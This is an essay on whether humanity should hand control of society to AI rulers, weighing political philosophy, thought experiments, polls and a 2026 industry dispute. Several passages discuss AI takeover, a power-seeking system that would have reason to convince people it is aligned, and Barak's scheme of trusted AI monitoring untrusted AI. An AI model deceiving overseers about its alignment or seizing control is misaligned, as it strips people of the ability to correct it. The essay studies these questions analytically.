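In *The Liberty of Ancients Compared with that of Moderns*, a lecture given in Paris in 1819, the writer and politician Benjamin Constant argued that the liberty of the ancients no longer suited anyone. Citizens of the ancient republics met in the public square to decide on war and judge their officials, but they had little private freedom. In Sparta, the musician Terpander couldn't even add a string to his lyre without offending the magistrates. Constant argued that a citizen of a large modern state is one among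 so many that he almost never notices his own influence, but he has far more to enjoy in private. If he traded private liberty for political liberty, he would give up more than the ancients did and get less in return.

The arithmetic of voting supports this. About 6,000 men attended a big meeting of the Athenian assembly. If a vote there was expected to split evenly, with a forecast error of 3 percentage points, each man had about a 1 in 450 chance of deciding it. Among a million voters, the chance would be 1 in 75,000. A man who attended all 40 or so meetings a year and cast one such vote at each would have decided a vote about once every 11 years on average.

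Constant thought that modern people should not ignore politics. He compared them to rich men who hire stewards to save time but, unless they are fools, still check the accounts. That reason for checking disappears if the stewards are certain to be honest, as we assume here. But Constant also thought that people want to develop themselves as well as be happy, which even a perfect steward can't do for them, and that political liberty is the best means of self-development.

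In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin separated the question of who governs a person from the question of how much the government interferes with them. "Negative" liberty depends only on the second, so a liberal-minded despot could leave his subjects with plenty of it. Berlin suggested that original thinkers may have suffered less persecution in the Prussia of Frederick the Great than in many democracies. On this view, someone left alone by an AI ruler has as much negative liberty as someone left alone by a parliament.

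In a 1987 essay on political equality, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished a citizen's impact, the difference she makes with her own vote, from the difference she can make by persuading others. In a country of millions, her impact is so small that it can hardly matter to her as a form of power. Dworkin valued equal votes mainly because they show that the community counts her as a full member and because politics lets her act on her moral convictions. A woman who marches against a war, for example, is refusing to go along with it as well as trying to stop it.

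An AI government could let her march every weekend. But Dworkin also thought that people can't engage in politics as moral agents unless they sense that what they do can make a difference. If no march could affect what the government did, she could still express her convictions, but she could no longer act on them in the way he had in mind.

### Brennan's argument

Brennan (2012), in *Political Liberty*, gives the fullest case that most people get little from their political liberties, by which he means only the rights to vote and run for office. He asks how bad it would be for a random person to lose them. Philosophers have offered seven reasons for thinking it would be very bad. They say that people need these rights in order to:

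- A: live a full and good life
- B: have other people's respect and their own
- C: make the government respond to their interests
- D: help to shape their society and so feel at home in it
- E: live autonomously
- F: educate themselves and take a broader view
- G: express their attitudes about politics

His argument then has two premises:

1. Reasons A to G fail to show that the political liberties are valuable to most people.
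2. There is probably no further reason to think that they are.

Conclusion: the political liberties are not valuable to most people.

Brennan allows one exception. If justice requires democracy, and living in a just society is good for each person, then everyone has that reason to value their vote.

Brennan devotes much of his argument to the first premise. He answers reason A by contrasting Bob, a politician since his school days who dreams of being governor, with Amy, who saved up to open a dog-grooming shop. Bob needs the political liberties to live the life he wants, but Amy doesn't, and Brennan finds it offensive to suggest that her life is stunted because she stays out of politics. Reason C fails largely because one vote almost never decides an election.

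Brennan considers reason B the strongest. He replies by imagining a government that gives a red scarf to everyone except gay people, in a country where people see the scarf as a sign of full membership. Gay people would be right to demand scarves, but only because of a silly custom, and it would be better if nobody cared about scarves. He thinks people attach dignity to votes in the same way, and that this does harm because it makes them revere those in power.

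The second premise is harder to defend, since no list of reasons can rule out a further reason that isn't on it. But a bigger difficulty in applying the argument to AI is that Brennan asks only about one person losing the vote and explicitly leaves aside whether the political liberties are valuable in the aggregate. He points out that most people get nothing from their own freedom to do physics but benefit enormously from living where everyone has it.

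If everyone loses the right to vote, reason B is a much weaker objection to Brennan, because a government that took back everyone's scarf would not be insulting anyone in particular. Reason D is a stronger objection, because the residents of Upper Sandusky could shape their city only by voting together.

### A kind master is still a master

For Berlin, a despot's subjects are free as long as he leaves them alone. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, draws on the Roman idea that this isn't freedom, because a slave whose master lets him do as he pleases is still under the master's power. In Pettit's account, one agent dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices more or less at will, even if it never does. An employer who could fire staff for their politics therefore dominates them, even if the employer lets them say what they like at election time.

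In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, the law gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora. Pettit argues that she would remain unfree even if Torvald wished her nothing but good, and that to be free she needs a law that takes his power away. Pettit is most concerned about choices that matter for living well in a given society, such as where to live and whom to associate with. He thinks people have enough protection in these choices when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

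Pettit doesn't discuss AI, but his account doesn't require a ruler to be human or to have social rank. He defines an agent as a system that can fairly reliably achieve its goals in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of the world, and an AI system that ran a country would easily qualify. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, uses Pettit's earlier work to argue that "the pets of kind owners are still pets". Citizens couldn't overthrow a superintelligence as they can a government that stops listening to them. Sparrow thinks such a system would have to be unable to harm people, and that never wanting to would not be enough.

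An impersonal process, such as competition between firms and states, has no will and so doesn't dominate anyone, even if it sets the course of society and makes people poor or frightened. If an agent with power over them might appear one day, Pettit treats that as a reason to worry, not as domination that already exists. Software would dominate people if it could cut off the pension of anyone it judged undeserving, but not if it paid everyone the same pension under rules it couldn't alter.

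So it matters what "secure" means when we assume that personal agency is secure. If an AI ruler could take people's homes but never will, it dominates them. If it can't, people may be free in Pettit's sense in most of the choices that matter to them, even though something else decides where society is going. Bales's example of humans whose weapons keep AI systems away from Earth might be such a case.

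But Pettit expects people to get this security against a state by controlling it together, through elections, courts and protest. In his test, a resident who doesn't want a new prison near her home should have good reason to think the decision to put it there was just tough luck and not the result of hostility towards her. An AI government might pass the test if people could inspect its reasons and block unfair decisions, but then they would have kept some collective control.

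Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, objects that Sparrow's argument would also show that people should not want a perfectly good God to exist, since such a God could interfere at will and nobody could overthrow him. Luck also imagines humans so corrupted by luxury that they decide to attack any alien civilisation that has superintelligent AI or is close to having it. He argues that an AI system that could stop them would be better than one that could never act against their interests. He concludes that people should want as much freedom as they can have while someone is still able to interfere for the right reasons, as parents can with children.

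The comparison with God will persuade only people who would welcome a God, and not everyone would. The journalist Christopher Hitchens, for example, compared living under an all-powerful God to living in a celestial North Korea. Luck's alien example shows that it can be good for somebody to be able to stop people from committing atrocities. That is a reason to limit collective decisions, but not to deny humans a say in everything else. Luck is also not confident that a friendly AI system would be the right kind of ruler.

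### Nobody's inferior

Niko Kolodny thinks Pettit has misidentified what is wrong with having a master. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), he argues that people object to standing beneath another person in a social hierarchy. Equal votes help because no citizen then has more say than another over a decision that binds them both.

This objection doesn't apply to an AI ruler in the same way. Kolodny (2025) repeats in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* that only natural individuals can be one another's superiors or inferiors. Being subject to an AI system with no social rank would then be no more degrading than being subject to the weather. If the system treated everyone alike, people might even be more equal than they are now. Sparks and Jayaram (2022) make a similar case in *Rule by Automation* for using automated systems to avoid human discretion in government,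 because this would help remove domination and hierarchy among people.

Pettit quotes Kolodny's remark that the state is, "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people". If the officials were AI systems, there might be no people behind the state's decisions. More likely, though, somebody could change the systems' instructions, and that person would have a power over others that the others did not have in return. The baker in Lyon could object to this inequality between her and the 25 people who steer her world, however politely their machines treated her.

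Impersonal processes can also create a hierarchy among people. Kolodny discusses a city where cab drivers pass a person of colour to pick up a white person further back in the queue. No single driver controls where the person they pass goes, but the drivers' habits leave white people with more power than others. Kolodny doubts that "domination" is the right word when nobody can identify a dominator, but he still counts this as inferiority. An AI system that learned from the drivers' records could reproduce the pattern without anyone choosing it.

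It is also unclear how long an AI ruler would lack social rank. Kolodny excludes corporate bodies because it makes little sense to compare a person's standing with that of a state or a company. An AI system with a name and a voice, which people flatter and try not to offend, might be easier to compare with a person. If people came to see it as a superior being, Kolodny's complaint might apply to it too.

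### Losing the habit

Alexis de Tocqueville worried mainly about what happens to people when someone else looks after everything, and less about power or rank. In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), he described a mild despotism that might arise in democratic countries. It would provide for people's needs, manage their main concerns and cover society with small, complicated rules, but it would rarely force anyone to do anything. It would resemble a parent who tried to keep children dependent for ever instead of preparing them for adulthood. Tocqueville thought it could coexist with elections, in which people would briefly leave their dependence to choose their master and then return to it.

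Tocqueville mainly disputes the assumption that people would keep their personal agency without a share in collective decisions. If he is right, people who stop managing their common affairs will slowly lose the ability to manage their own. This danger doesn't depend on who or what is in charge. An AI government could spare people far more trouble than a nineteenth-century ministry could, and so could an impersonal process, such as a market that sold everyone an assistant for every decision.

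Tocqueville admired juries and town meetings because he thought they taught people to govern, and there is some evidence for this. John Gastil, Pierre Deess and Phil Weiser (2002) found that Americans who served on a criminal jury that reached a verdict were more likely to vote afterwards than jurors whose trials ended without one. Taking part in one public decision may lead people to take part in others, but the study doesn't show that jurors get better at running their own lives.

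### The slave who gets a vote

The philosopher Robert Nozick told the "Tale of the Slave" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). It has nine steps:

1. You are the slave of a brutal master who beats you whenever he likes.
2. He becomes kinder, beats you only for breaking known rules and gives you some free time.
3. He has many slaves and shares things among them fairly, according to need and merit.
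4. He requires you all to work for him only three days a week.
5. He lets you all live and work wherever you like, as long as you send him three-sevenths of your wages. He can still change that share, call you back in an emergency and forbid dangerous activities such as mountain climbing.
6. He hands these powers to his 10,000 other slaves, who decide by voting. You have no vote.
7. The 10,000 let you join their discussions and try to persuade them.
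8. They let you fill in a ballot, which they will open only if they split 5,000 to 5,000. This has never happened.
9. They count your ballot along with theirs.

Nozick asks which step made this no longer the tale of a slave. Many people feel that step 9 is a real improvement on step 8, but in both steps your ballot matters only if the others tie. If their votes were evenly balanced and as hard to predict as before, the chance of a tie would be about 1 in 750 in both steps. Your vote has the same power in each, and only the standing that comes with it differs. Anyone who prefers step 9 must therefore care about being one of the voters, which Brennan would say is like wanting a red scarf.

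The story is less useful for testing premise 3 as a whole, because your own life is never left free. Even at step 9, the others can take most of your wages or ban your hobbies. Much of readers' unease may come from this, and Nozick wanted them to feel it about modern democracies.

To make the tale fit the AI case better, suppose all 10,001 of you go from step 9 back to step 5, but the master is now an AI system that takes no wages and forbids nothing except violence. Each of you loses a tiny chance of deciding a vote, but you all remain equal to one another. If this still seems like a serious loss, neither the power of one vote nor equality among the voters can explain why. The reason might be that the master could change its mind, as Pettit would say, or that the 10,001 of you used to govern yourselves.

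### The Culture

Iain M. Banks's science-fiction novels describe a civilisation called the Culture, where enormously intelligent machines called Minds run the big ships and habitats. People don't need money, live for about 400 years in perfect health and do more or less what they like. Banks writes in *Consider Phlebas* (1987) that the Culture can satisfy every desire from within itself except "the urge not to feel useless". It therefore sends people out to help, and sometimes to manipulate, less advanced civilisations.

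The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky complains in *Amputation of Destiny* (2008) that the Minds have taken over as the main characters. He finds the same problem in C. S. Lewis's Narnia, where four children help to defeat the White Witch although the lion Aslan could have done so without them. People need to be needed, but the Minds don't need the Culture's humans, whose good works they could do better and faster themselves. Yudkowsky asks whether readers would prefer the same health, wealth and freedom without any Minds. He would like existing people to grow more intelligent at a comfortable pace and then decide for themselves what sort of galaxy to create.

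The complaint combines the loss of useful work with the loss of a say in collective decisions. If the Minds did all the science and rescue work but carried out whatever humans voted for, people would steer their civilisation and still feel useless. If the Minds instead made every political decision but left medicine, art and exploration to humans, people would have plenty of useful work but no say in where their civilisation went. Readers who find only the first case depressing care about usefulness, which is mostly a matter of personal agency.

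Yudkowsky's worry that humans would stop being the main characters applies to powerful new beings living alongside them. An impersonal process can make people's work pointless, but it doesn't take that role from them. This is partly why he thinks the first superintelligence should, if possible, have no subjective experience. Humans would then not have to share the world with a superior kind of person before deciding whether they wanted to.

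The Culture is also an imperfect example of life without collective control, because its citizens can call a referendum on almost anything, as Banks explains in *A Few Notes on the Culture* (1994). One reader of Yudkowsky's essay defends the Minds for another reason, arguing that humans need them for protection from other humans who want to rule. Someone who shares this fear might happily live under the Minds and still think people had given something up.

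### Two islands

A third case is meant to isolate the share in collective decisions. Two islands have the same climate, houses, schools and laws. On the first, people vote every ten years on whether to change anything, and so far they have always voted not to. On the second, an AI system keeps everything the same, and no vote, petition or strike will ever change anything. The system is physically unable to interfere with anyone's private life. Nobody on either island ranks above their neighbours, and everyone has people who need them.

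A person who would be equally happy to live on either island agrees with premise 3. Someone who prefers the first can't be motivated by safety, status or usefulness, because these are the same on both. They must care about being able to change society with others, even if they never do. The second island resembles life after the AI handover that Teslo objects to.

Defenders of premise 3 have a good reply from history. Most people have lived in societies they had no realistic hope of changing, and they still cared about their children, their work and their gods. It would be odd to say that a villager in 1300 missed most of what makes life worth living. But medieval villagers often made rules together about grazing and harvesting on shared fields, so many of them did have a say in something larger than their own households.

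The second island becomes less attractive if its people start to want something different. A deaf woman might want all the island's children to learn sign language, so that she can talk to anyone she meets. A father might want his daughter to walk to school on streets without cars. These are wishes about their own lives, but both depend on other people changing what they do. The woman can teach her friends to sign, and the father can walk with his daughter, but they can get the rest only through some kind of collective decision.

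This is a serious problem for premise 3, which treats control over one's own life as separate from influence over society. The two overlap wherever people want something they can only have together. An AI system could avoid the problem by giving people what they jointly wanted, but it would then be responding to them, so they would have regained some influence.

The reason the second island can't change also seems to matter. If there were no AI system and the islanders couldn't remove the cars because the only hospital was too far away to reach on foot, they would have much less to resent, even though their streets would be the same. So part of the objection to the second island is that another agent has the final say. But even without the AI system, the father couldn't get what he wanted for his daughter.

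### Whether people value taking part

Thought experiments show what people think they would mind, which may not be what affects them. Switzerland seemed to offer a better test because its 26 cantons differ in how easily citizens can force a referendum or propose a law. In *Happiness, Economy and Institutions* (2000), Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer rated each canton's direct democracy from 1 to 6 and compared the ratings with the life satisfaction reported by more than 6,000 residents. The share of residents who gave their lives the highest score was about 2.8 percentage points higher for each extra point of direct democracy, other things equal. This implied a gap of about 11 percentage points between Geneva, which had the weakest rights, and Basel-Landschaft, which had the strongest.

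People in cantons with more direct democracy might be happier because they get better policies, or also because they have the right to take part in decisions. Frey and Stutzer tried to separate these explanations by looking at foreign residents, who live under the same policies but can't vote on them. The link between direct democracy and happiness was weaker among foreigners, which they took as evidence that citizens also benefit from the right to take part. They call this benefit "procedural utility", meaning satisfaction with how people reach a decision, whatever they decide.

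Later studies did not confirm the result. French- and Italian-speaking cantons tend to have less direct democracy than German-speaking ones, and people in different language regions may differ in how happy they are or how they answer questions about happiness. Even the most striking comparison has this problem, because Geneva is French-speaking and Basel-Landschaft is German-speaking. David Dorn and colleagues (2008) used newer data and found no robust link between direct democracy and life satisfaction once they accounted for cultural differences. Isabelle Stadelmann-Steffen and Adrian Vatter (2012) also found no robust effect on happiness, although direct democracy seemed to be related to people's satisfaction with how democracy worked.

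The lack of an effect makes it hard to claim that extra opportunities to take part noticeably improve most people's lives. But all these studies compare people with a lot of political influence to people with somewhat less. Someone in Geneva can still vote in elections and national referendums, so the result doesn't show that she would be just as happy with no vote at all.

Benjamin Olken (2010) found a clearer benefit in an experiment in 49 Indonesian villages that were choosing local development projects, such as roads or wells. Some villages, selected at random, chose by direct vote, and in the others a meeting of representatives decided. The two methods led to broadly similar projects, but villagers who had voted directly were much more satisfied, expected to benefit more, and said they were more willing to contribute.

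This is better evidence than the Swiss comparison because chance determined which villages voted, and the projects were similar enough that they can't easily explain the difference in satisfaction. But it concerns satisfaction with a particular project, not with life as a whole. The villagers also knew their votes were binding, so the experiment doesn't show that people would get the same satisfaction from votes that an AI government could ignore.

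## Whether humans or AI systems should set the direction of the future

People can value a say in collective decisions and still use it badly. Garfinkel pointed out that missing a chance to take control of the future is bad only if people would have improved on the default. A case for human control therefore needs some reason to think that people would use it well.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that leaving the future to competition would produce a world worth 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. If people took control, they might choose well and get a world worth 90, or choose badly and get one worth 20. Taking control beats the default on average only if people have at least about a 43 per cent chance of choosing well. With a 40 per cent chance, they would average 48, slightly worse than the default. But if they could later replace half of their bad choices with good ones, they would average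 69, so people who can correct their mistakes can beat the default without being especially wise.

### Descendants who disagree with us

Hanson, the economist who doubts that anyone can aim at the far future, also doubts that AI threatens something humanity would otherwise keep. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's argument in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* People who worry about AI fear future AI systems much more than future humans. They think AI systems are more likely to kill people and overthrow governments, and more likely to have values that would make the future nearly worthless. Hanson thinks both beliefs are wrong and concludes that the extra fear is just prejudice against outsiders.

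One of Hanson's reasons is that AI systems will be fairly similar to us, because companies will design them to fill jobs that humans do now, and laws and social pressure will restrain them as they restrain people. His other reason is that our human descendants will be less similar to us than we assume. Values have changed enormously over history, and Hanson thinks competition, chance and new technology caused most of that change, rather than careful thought about ethics. Even if nobody ever builds advanced AI, people living ten generations from now, or after the economy has doubled ten times, may have values we would find alien.

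Carlsmith thinks the claim about similarity needs more argument. A system can learn to do an accountant's job without acquiring an accountant's values, and laws may stop protecting people once AI systems hold most of the hard power. One commenter defends Hanson by arguing that AI systems might not unite against humans, just as clever people have never united against everyone else. A system planning a takeover would have to tell others, and any of them might report it. Another commenter replies that this assumes many of the systems are reliably on our side.

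Carlsmith takes the claim about descendants more seriously. He suspects that Hanson exaggerates how much the ancient Greeks would dislike modern values if they had time to reflect, but he accepts the prediction for the sake of argument. If our descendants' values will drift until their world is worthless by our standards, then anyone who cares about the future has a reason to seek more control over it. Drift may make AI less of a special case, but it doesn't make it acceptable to lose the future either to AI or to descendants with such different values.

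Hanson asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks failed to make us more like them. Carlsmith replies that almost everyone is glad of whatever process gave them their values. Even beings who wanted as much suffering as possible would be glad that we hadn't interfered. It is more useful to ask whether the Greeks themselves would be glad if they understood everything. Aristotle defended slavery, but if good arguments could have changed his mind, preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. Hanson can't offer this reassurance, because he denies that reasoning had much to do with the change in values.

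Hanson's own measure also suggests that AI could make value drift much worse for people now alive. An economy that grows by 3 per cent a year takes about 235 years to double ten times. If AI made it double every year, ten doublings would take a decade, and most of the people who held the old values would still be alive to see the change. This argument depends on values changing with the economy, not just with each new generation.

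Carlsmith is nevertheless uneasy about seeking this kind of control, even though it can leave room for moral progress that people would endorse on reflection and needn't involve brainwashing anyone. In his example, a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who cares only about making paperclips, and somebody diverts it to a button that will create Bill, who cares about moral duty. Nobody has tampered with Sally's mind, because she never existed. Carlsmith still wonders what entitles anyone to divert the boulder, and thinks that people who try to shape the values of AI systems should feel the same discomfort. He adds that brainwashing is a more serious worry for today's AI, because training doesn't look much like creating a mind from scratch.

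Even if drift is a reason to steer the future, it doesn't settle whether humans or AI systems should steer. Someone horrified by the prospect of alien descendants might even prefer an AI system, because it could keep the same goals for far longer than any human government.

### The case for a handover

Teslo discusses an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander that describes several kinds of handover. Teslo thinks Alexander favours the one he calls "God". If people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, Alexander would rather let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity. He suggests asking it to arrange the world as it sees fit.

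Supporters of a handover also give more practical reasons, which combine into an argument like this:

1. A sufficiently advanced AI system would judge better than people how to run the world.
2. As long as people refuse to let it, some of them will die who could have lived.
3. People can't keep control for long anyway, because those who leave decisions to AI will outcompete those who don't.

Conclusion: humanity should hand over control deliberately, while it can still choose which system to trust.

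*AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that proponents compare this with self-driving cars. They say people should drive far less, if at all, once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

The comparison with driverless cars shows how much evidence the claim about judgment would need. Roughly 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles that Americans drive. A driverless fleet would have to cover about 250 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it was at least as safe, which is feasible. By the same arithmetic, an AI government would need 300 years without a catastrophe to show that it caused fewer than one a century. AI systems could accumulate 300 years of experience by running 300 towns for a year each, but a system might govern well while the townspeople could dismiss it and behave differently once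 nobody could.

"Judging better" also covers two abilities, predicting what a decision will do and weighing whether the result is worth it. An AI system might know far more than any health minister about which treatments save the most lives. But whether to spend the money on heart surgery for the old or nurseries for the young depends partly on what people care about, and they disagree. Even a ruler that wanted only to make everyone happy would have to compare one person's happiness with another's. In *Rule by AI*, Koenfucius (2026) put the idea of such a ruler to Claude, which answered that computing power can't supply a common unit of happiness. If two people each rate their lives at seven out of ten, they may not mean the same thing.

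About 60 million people die each year, so if an AI ruler could prevent every death, delaying the handover of power by a year would mean 60 million more deaths. But about 8.2 billion people are alive now. If a year of further testing lowered the chance that a handover would kill everyone by more than about 0.75 percentage points, the delay would save more lives than it lost, even without counting future generations.

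Most of the lives that AI could save don't depend on handing control to it. An AI system can design a cancer drug while a human regulator decides whether to approve it. Refusing to hand over control would lose only the lives that an AI ruler would save and that AI tools under human direction would not. That number could still be large, for instance if human governments fought a war that an AI ruler would have prevented.

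The argument from competition has support from inside the industry. Mowshowitz quotes a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, roon, who finds it easy to oppose handing over control in principle. But roon thinks betting on the machines has been the best predictor of any organisation's success for decades. In roon's view, organisations end up giving more and more of themselves to AI whatever they set out to do. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar mechanism.

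Competition gives more reason to expect that AI systems will end up in charge than that a single good one will. If the United States and China each handed control to its own AI system, the rivalry would continue between the systems, and competition might still set the world's direction. Alexander's version requires nearly everyone to accept the same system. Governments able to agree on that could probably also agree to hold back. A defender of handover could reply that agreeing once is easier than keeping a promise for centuries, and that a single AI system with final authority could enforce the agreement afterwards.

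### The case against

Opponents of letting AI systems set the direction of the future argue that people couldn't undo a mistaken handover, can't verify what an AI system values, would lose something valuable even if it ruled perfectly, and never consented to handing over control.

Human rulers have made terrible mistakes, but they die or lose power, and their successors can try something else. After a complete handover to AI, nobody could replace the ruler. In the invented example, people with a 40 per cent chance of choosing well averaged 69 because they could undo half of their bad choices. An AI ruler whose choices nobody could undo would need a 70 per cent chance of choosing well to match them. An AI that corrected its own mistakes could match them with a lower chance, but an AI with bad values wouldn't recognise its bad choices as mistakes.

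Nobody can yet check an AI system's values well enough to justify trusting it to set the direction of the future. Teslo asks how anyone could ever determine that an AI was benevolent. Christiano, an alignment researcher who thinks human deliberation steers society, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", partly because alignment was still so difficult. He didn't think the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

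Christiano was worried about AI systems gaining control against people's wishes, not about people giving it to them. Still, if engineers can't be sure of stopping one system from taking power, they can hardly certify that another deserves it. Alexander could agree and wait, since his proposal applies only once people are satisfied that the AI is fully aligned. But people can be mistaken about that, and a system that sought power would have strong reason to convince them it was aligned.

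Better tools for examining AI systems would weaken both of these objections, but not the objection from self-determination. Anyone who preferred the island where people could vote, even though nothing on it ever changed, thinks that people would lose something even under a flawless ruler. That preference doesn't show how much they would lose, and a person could value self-determination highly and still give it up to save a billion lives.

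The objection from consent is also about more than results. Teslo finds it hard to see how most of humanity would consent to a handover to AI systems, or what democracy would mean afterwards. Humanity's current course also lacks consent, since nobody agreed to the spread of farming or to today's arms races. But a handover would be worse because identifiable people would be choosing it on everyone else's behalf, and no later generation could withdraw its consent.

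### What Americans say they want

The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 people, selected to represent American adults, about futures that AI companies would count as successes. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, summarises the answers:

| Subject of the question, in Teslo's summary | Result |
|---|---|
| Living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% reject it |
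| Humans making all major decisions | 68% want this |
| An AI-run future | 67% view it negatively |
| Legal rights for AI | 72% oppose them |
| A world without work | 65% reject it, 20% welcome it, 15% are unsure |
| Pushing a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% would do it |
| Superintelligent AI agents | 45% want none to exist |

With a sample of this size, chance alone would move most of these figures by only about two percentage points either way. The wording of the questions probably matters more. According to Koenfucius, two-thirds of people rejected a pampered life like that of "pet dogs", with almost all work and decisions left to AI. The unflattering comparison may have led more people to reject it. The question also combines the loss of work, of everyday choices and of influence over society, so we can't tell from the answers which of these people would miss. The result is evidence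 against the assumption that comfort is enough, but it doesn't refute premise 3.

According to Koenfucius's interview, six in ten people also rejected a benevolent superintelligence that prevents harm. This scenario is closer to the handover Alexander has in mind, and the result suggests that many people object even when the AI is good.

Other polls have measured opinion on the speed of AI development rather than on who should be in charge. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five national polls from 2026 with different wordings, in which between 55 and 77 per cent of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. In another poll, reported in *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026), half of voters said it was moving too fast. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development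 but not stop it, which is hard to reconcile with the 58 per cent in the Blue Rose poll who would push the button. Pushing a button is quick and demands nothing of the respondent, so it may attract people who would hesitate over an actual ban.

All of these polls are American, and a handover would bind everyone else too.

### The dispute of November and December 2026

In October 2026, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave a lecture at Harvard against what he called the AI industry's "silent consensus" that machines will inevitably replace humans as the driving force in society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that the consensus is a shared intuition that this is inevitable, not agreement that it is good. OpenAI published a version of the lecture on 18 November as *The Silent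 Consensus*, with a note that the views were Ball's own.

In her essay, published a week earlier, Teslo describes an unnamed employee of a big AI company who told her that rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome. He saw no other option once superintelligence existed, and thought it much better than everyone dying. Teslo also overheard people say that it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced them, though she thinks this view is uncommon.

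Williams (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that Teslo estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports a handover, with even higher support inside the AI companies. Teslo is a single observer who had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before writing the essay. Ball also told Mills that the view was extremely common in AI safety circles, though some who hold it think it is bad. The alignment researcher Jan Leike rejected Ball's account and disavowed the idea.

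At a *New York Times* event in November, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI".

On 25 November, Axios published Mills's report that such statements were aimed at a view common inside Anthropic. Unnamed people familiar with internal discussions said that some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills linked this view to the worldview of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, citing his remark in February that people will want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". Mills also cited a 2024 essay in which Amodei imagined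 one possible economy where AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in humans, perhaps based on human values.

But according to the report, Amodei had also said that there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson quoted in it said that Amodei had often advocated human control of AI, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

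Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that Amodei opposes letting AI govern but often supports letting it complete particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Amodei also said it may make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI, to limit job losses or to keep AI from developing more powerful AI with too little supervision. Axios told Castro it stood by its reporting.

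The distinction is reasonable, though some cases fall in between. Suppose a city tells an AI system to send ambulances wherever they will save the most lives. The system makes thousands of life-or-death decisions, but the council set the goal and can change it, so the council keeps control in Chin and colleagues' sense. If the system also decided how to split the city's budget between ambulances and schools, it would be governing. Amodei's remark about life-critical cases fits the first arrangement. The imagined economy is harder to classify, because deciding what to reward in people largely determines how they live.

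A society could also automate one task after another until nobody understood how the whole system worked. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. Elected officials might then still have the right to change any goal but not understand enough to decide which ones to change.

Writers outside the company disagree about whether to believe the denial. Williams thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Mowshowitz thinks the denial matches what Amodei has consistently said in public, and calls the Axios framing uncharitable.

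Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Castro points out that the stated positions of Amodei and his rivals are closer than their quarrel makes them seem. Altman, Wang and Amodei all say AI should not govern, and all run companies or divisions that are automating more and more human work.

### Looking for a stable alternative

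Rejecting a handover is easier than describing an alternative. Mowshowitz argues that, apart from not building superintelligence, every alternative he knows of is either worse or too unstable to last. In his view, most AI companies know that the public doesn't want a handover but have no better plan, so they talk vaguely about democracy and hope that somebody, perhaps with help from AI systems, will find a solution.

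One alternative is to have trusted AI systems watch untrusted ones. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, whose proposal Mowshowitz discusses, wants people to stay in control by monitoring AI closely and keeping aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones. Misaligned systems would then never gain enough relative capability to endanger the world. Barak says that on the current path people would quickly lose control. His plan needs a cap on how fast AI improves, and he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

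On 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*, by OpenAI, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), AI companies would agree on limits that could rise over time, and would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

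The plan partly addresses Amodei's complaint about slogans, since companies that kept to its limits would have to build different products. Much of Mowshowitz's point still stands, because the plan keeps humans in control by delaying the most capable systems until somebody can show that they are safe.

The limits would require a way to measure capability. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a 1 in 5 chance has a perplexity of 5, and lower is better. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A company could use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, to make a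 model far better at long projects without changing its perplexity. Kaplan thinks a limit on perplexity would push companies to do this.

Perplexity is also an odd way to compare AI with people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even fairly small language models predicted the next word better than humans, though those models were far worse than humans at almost everything else.

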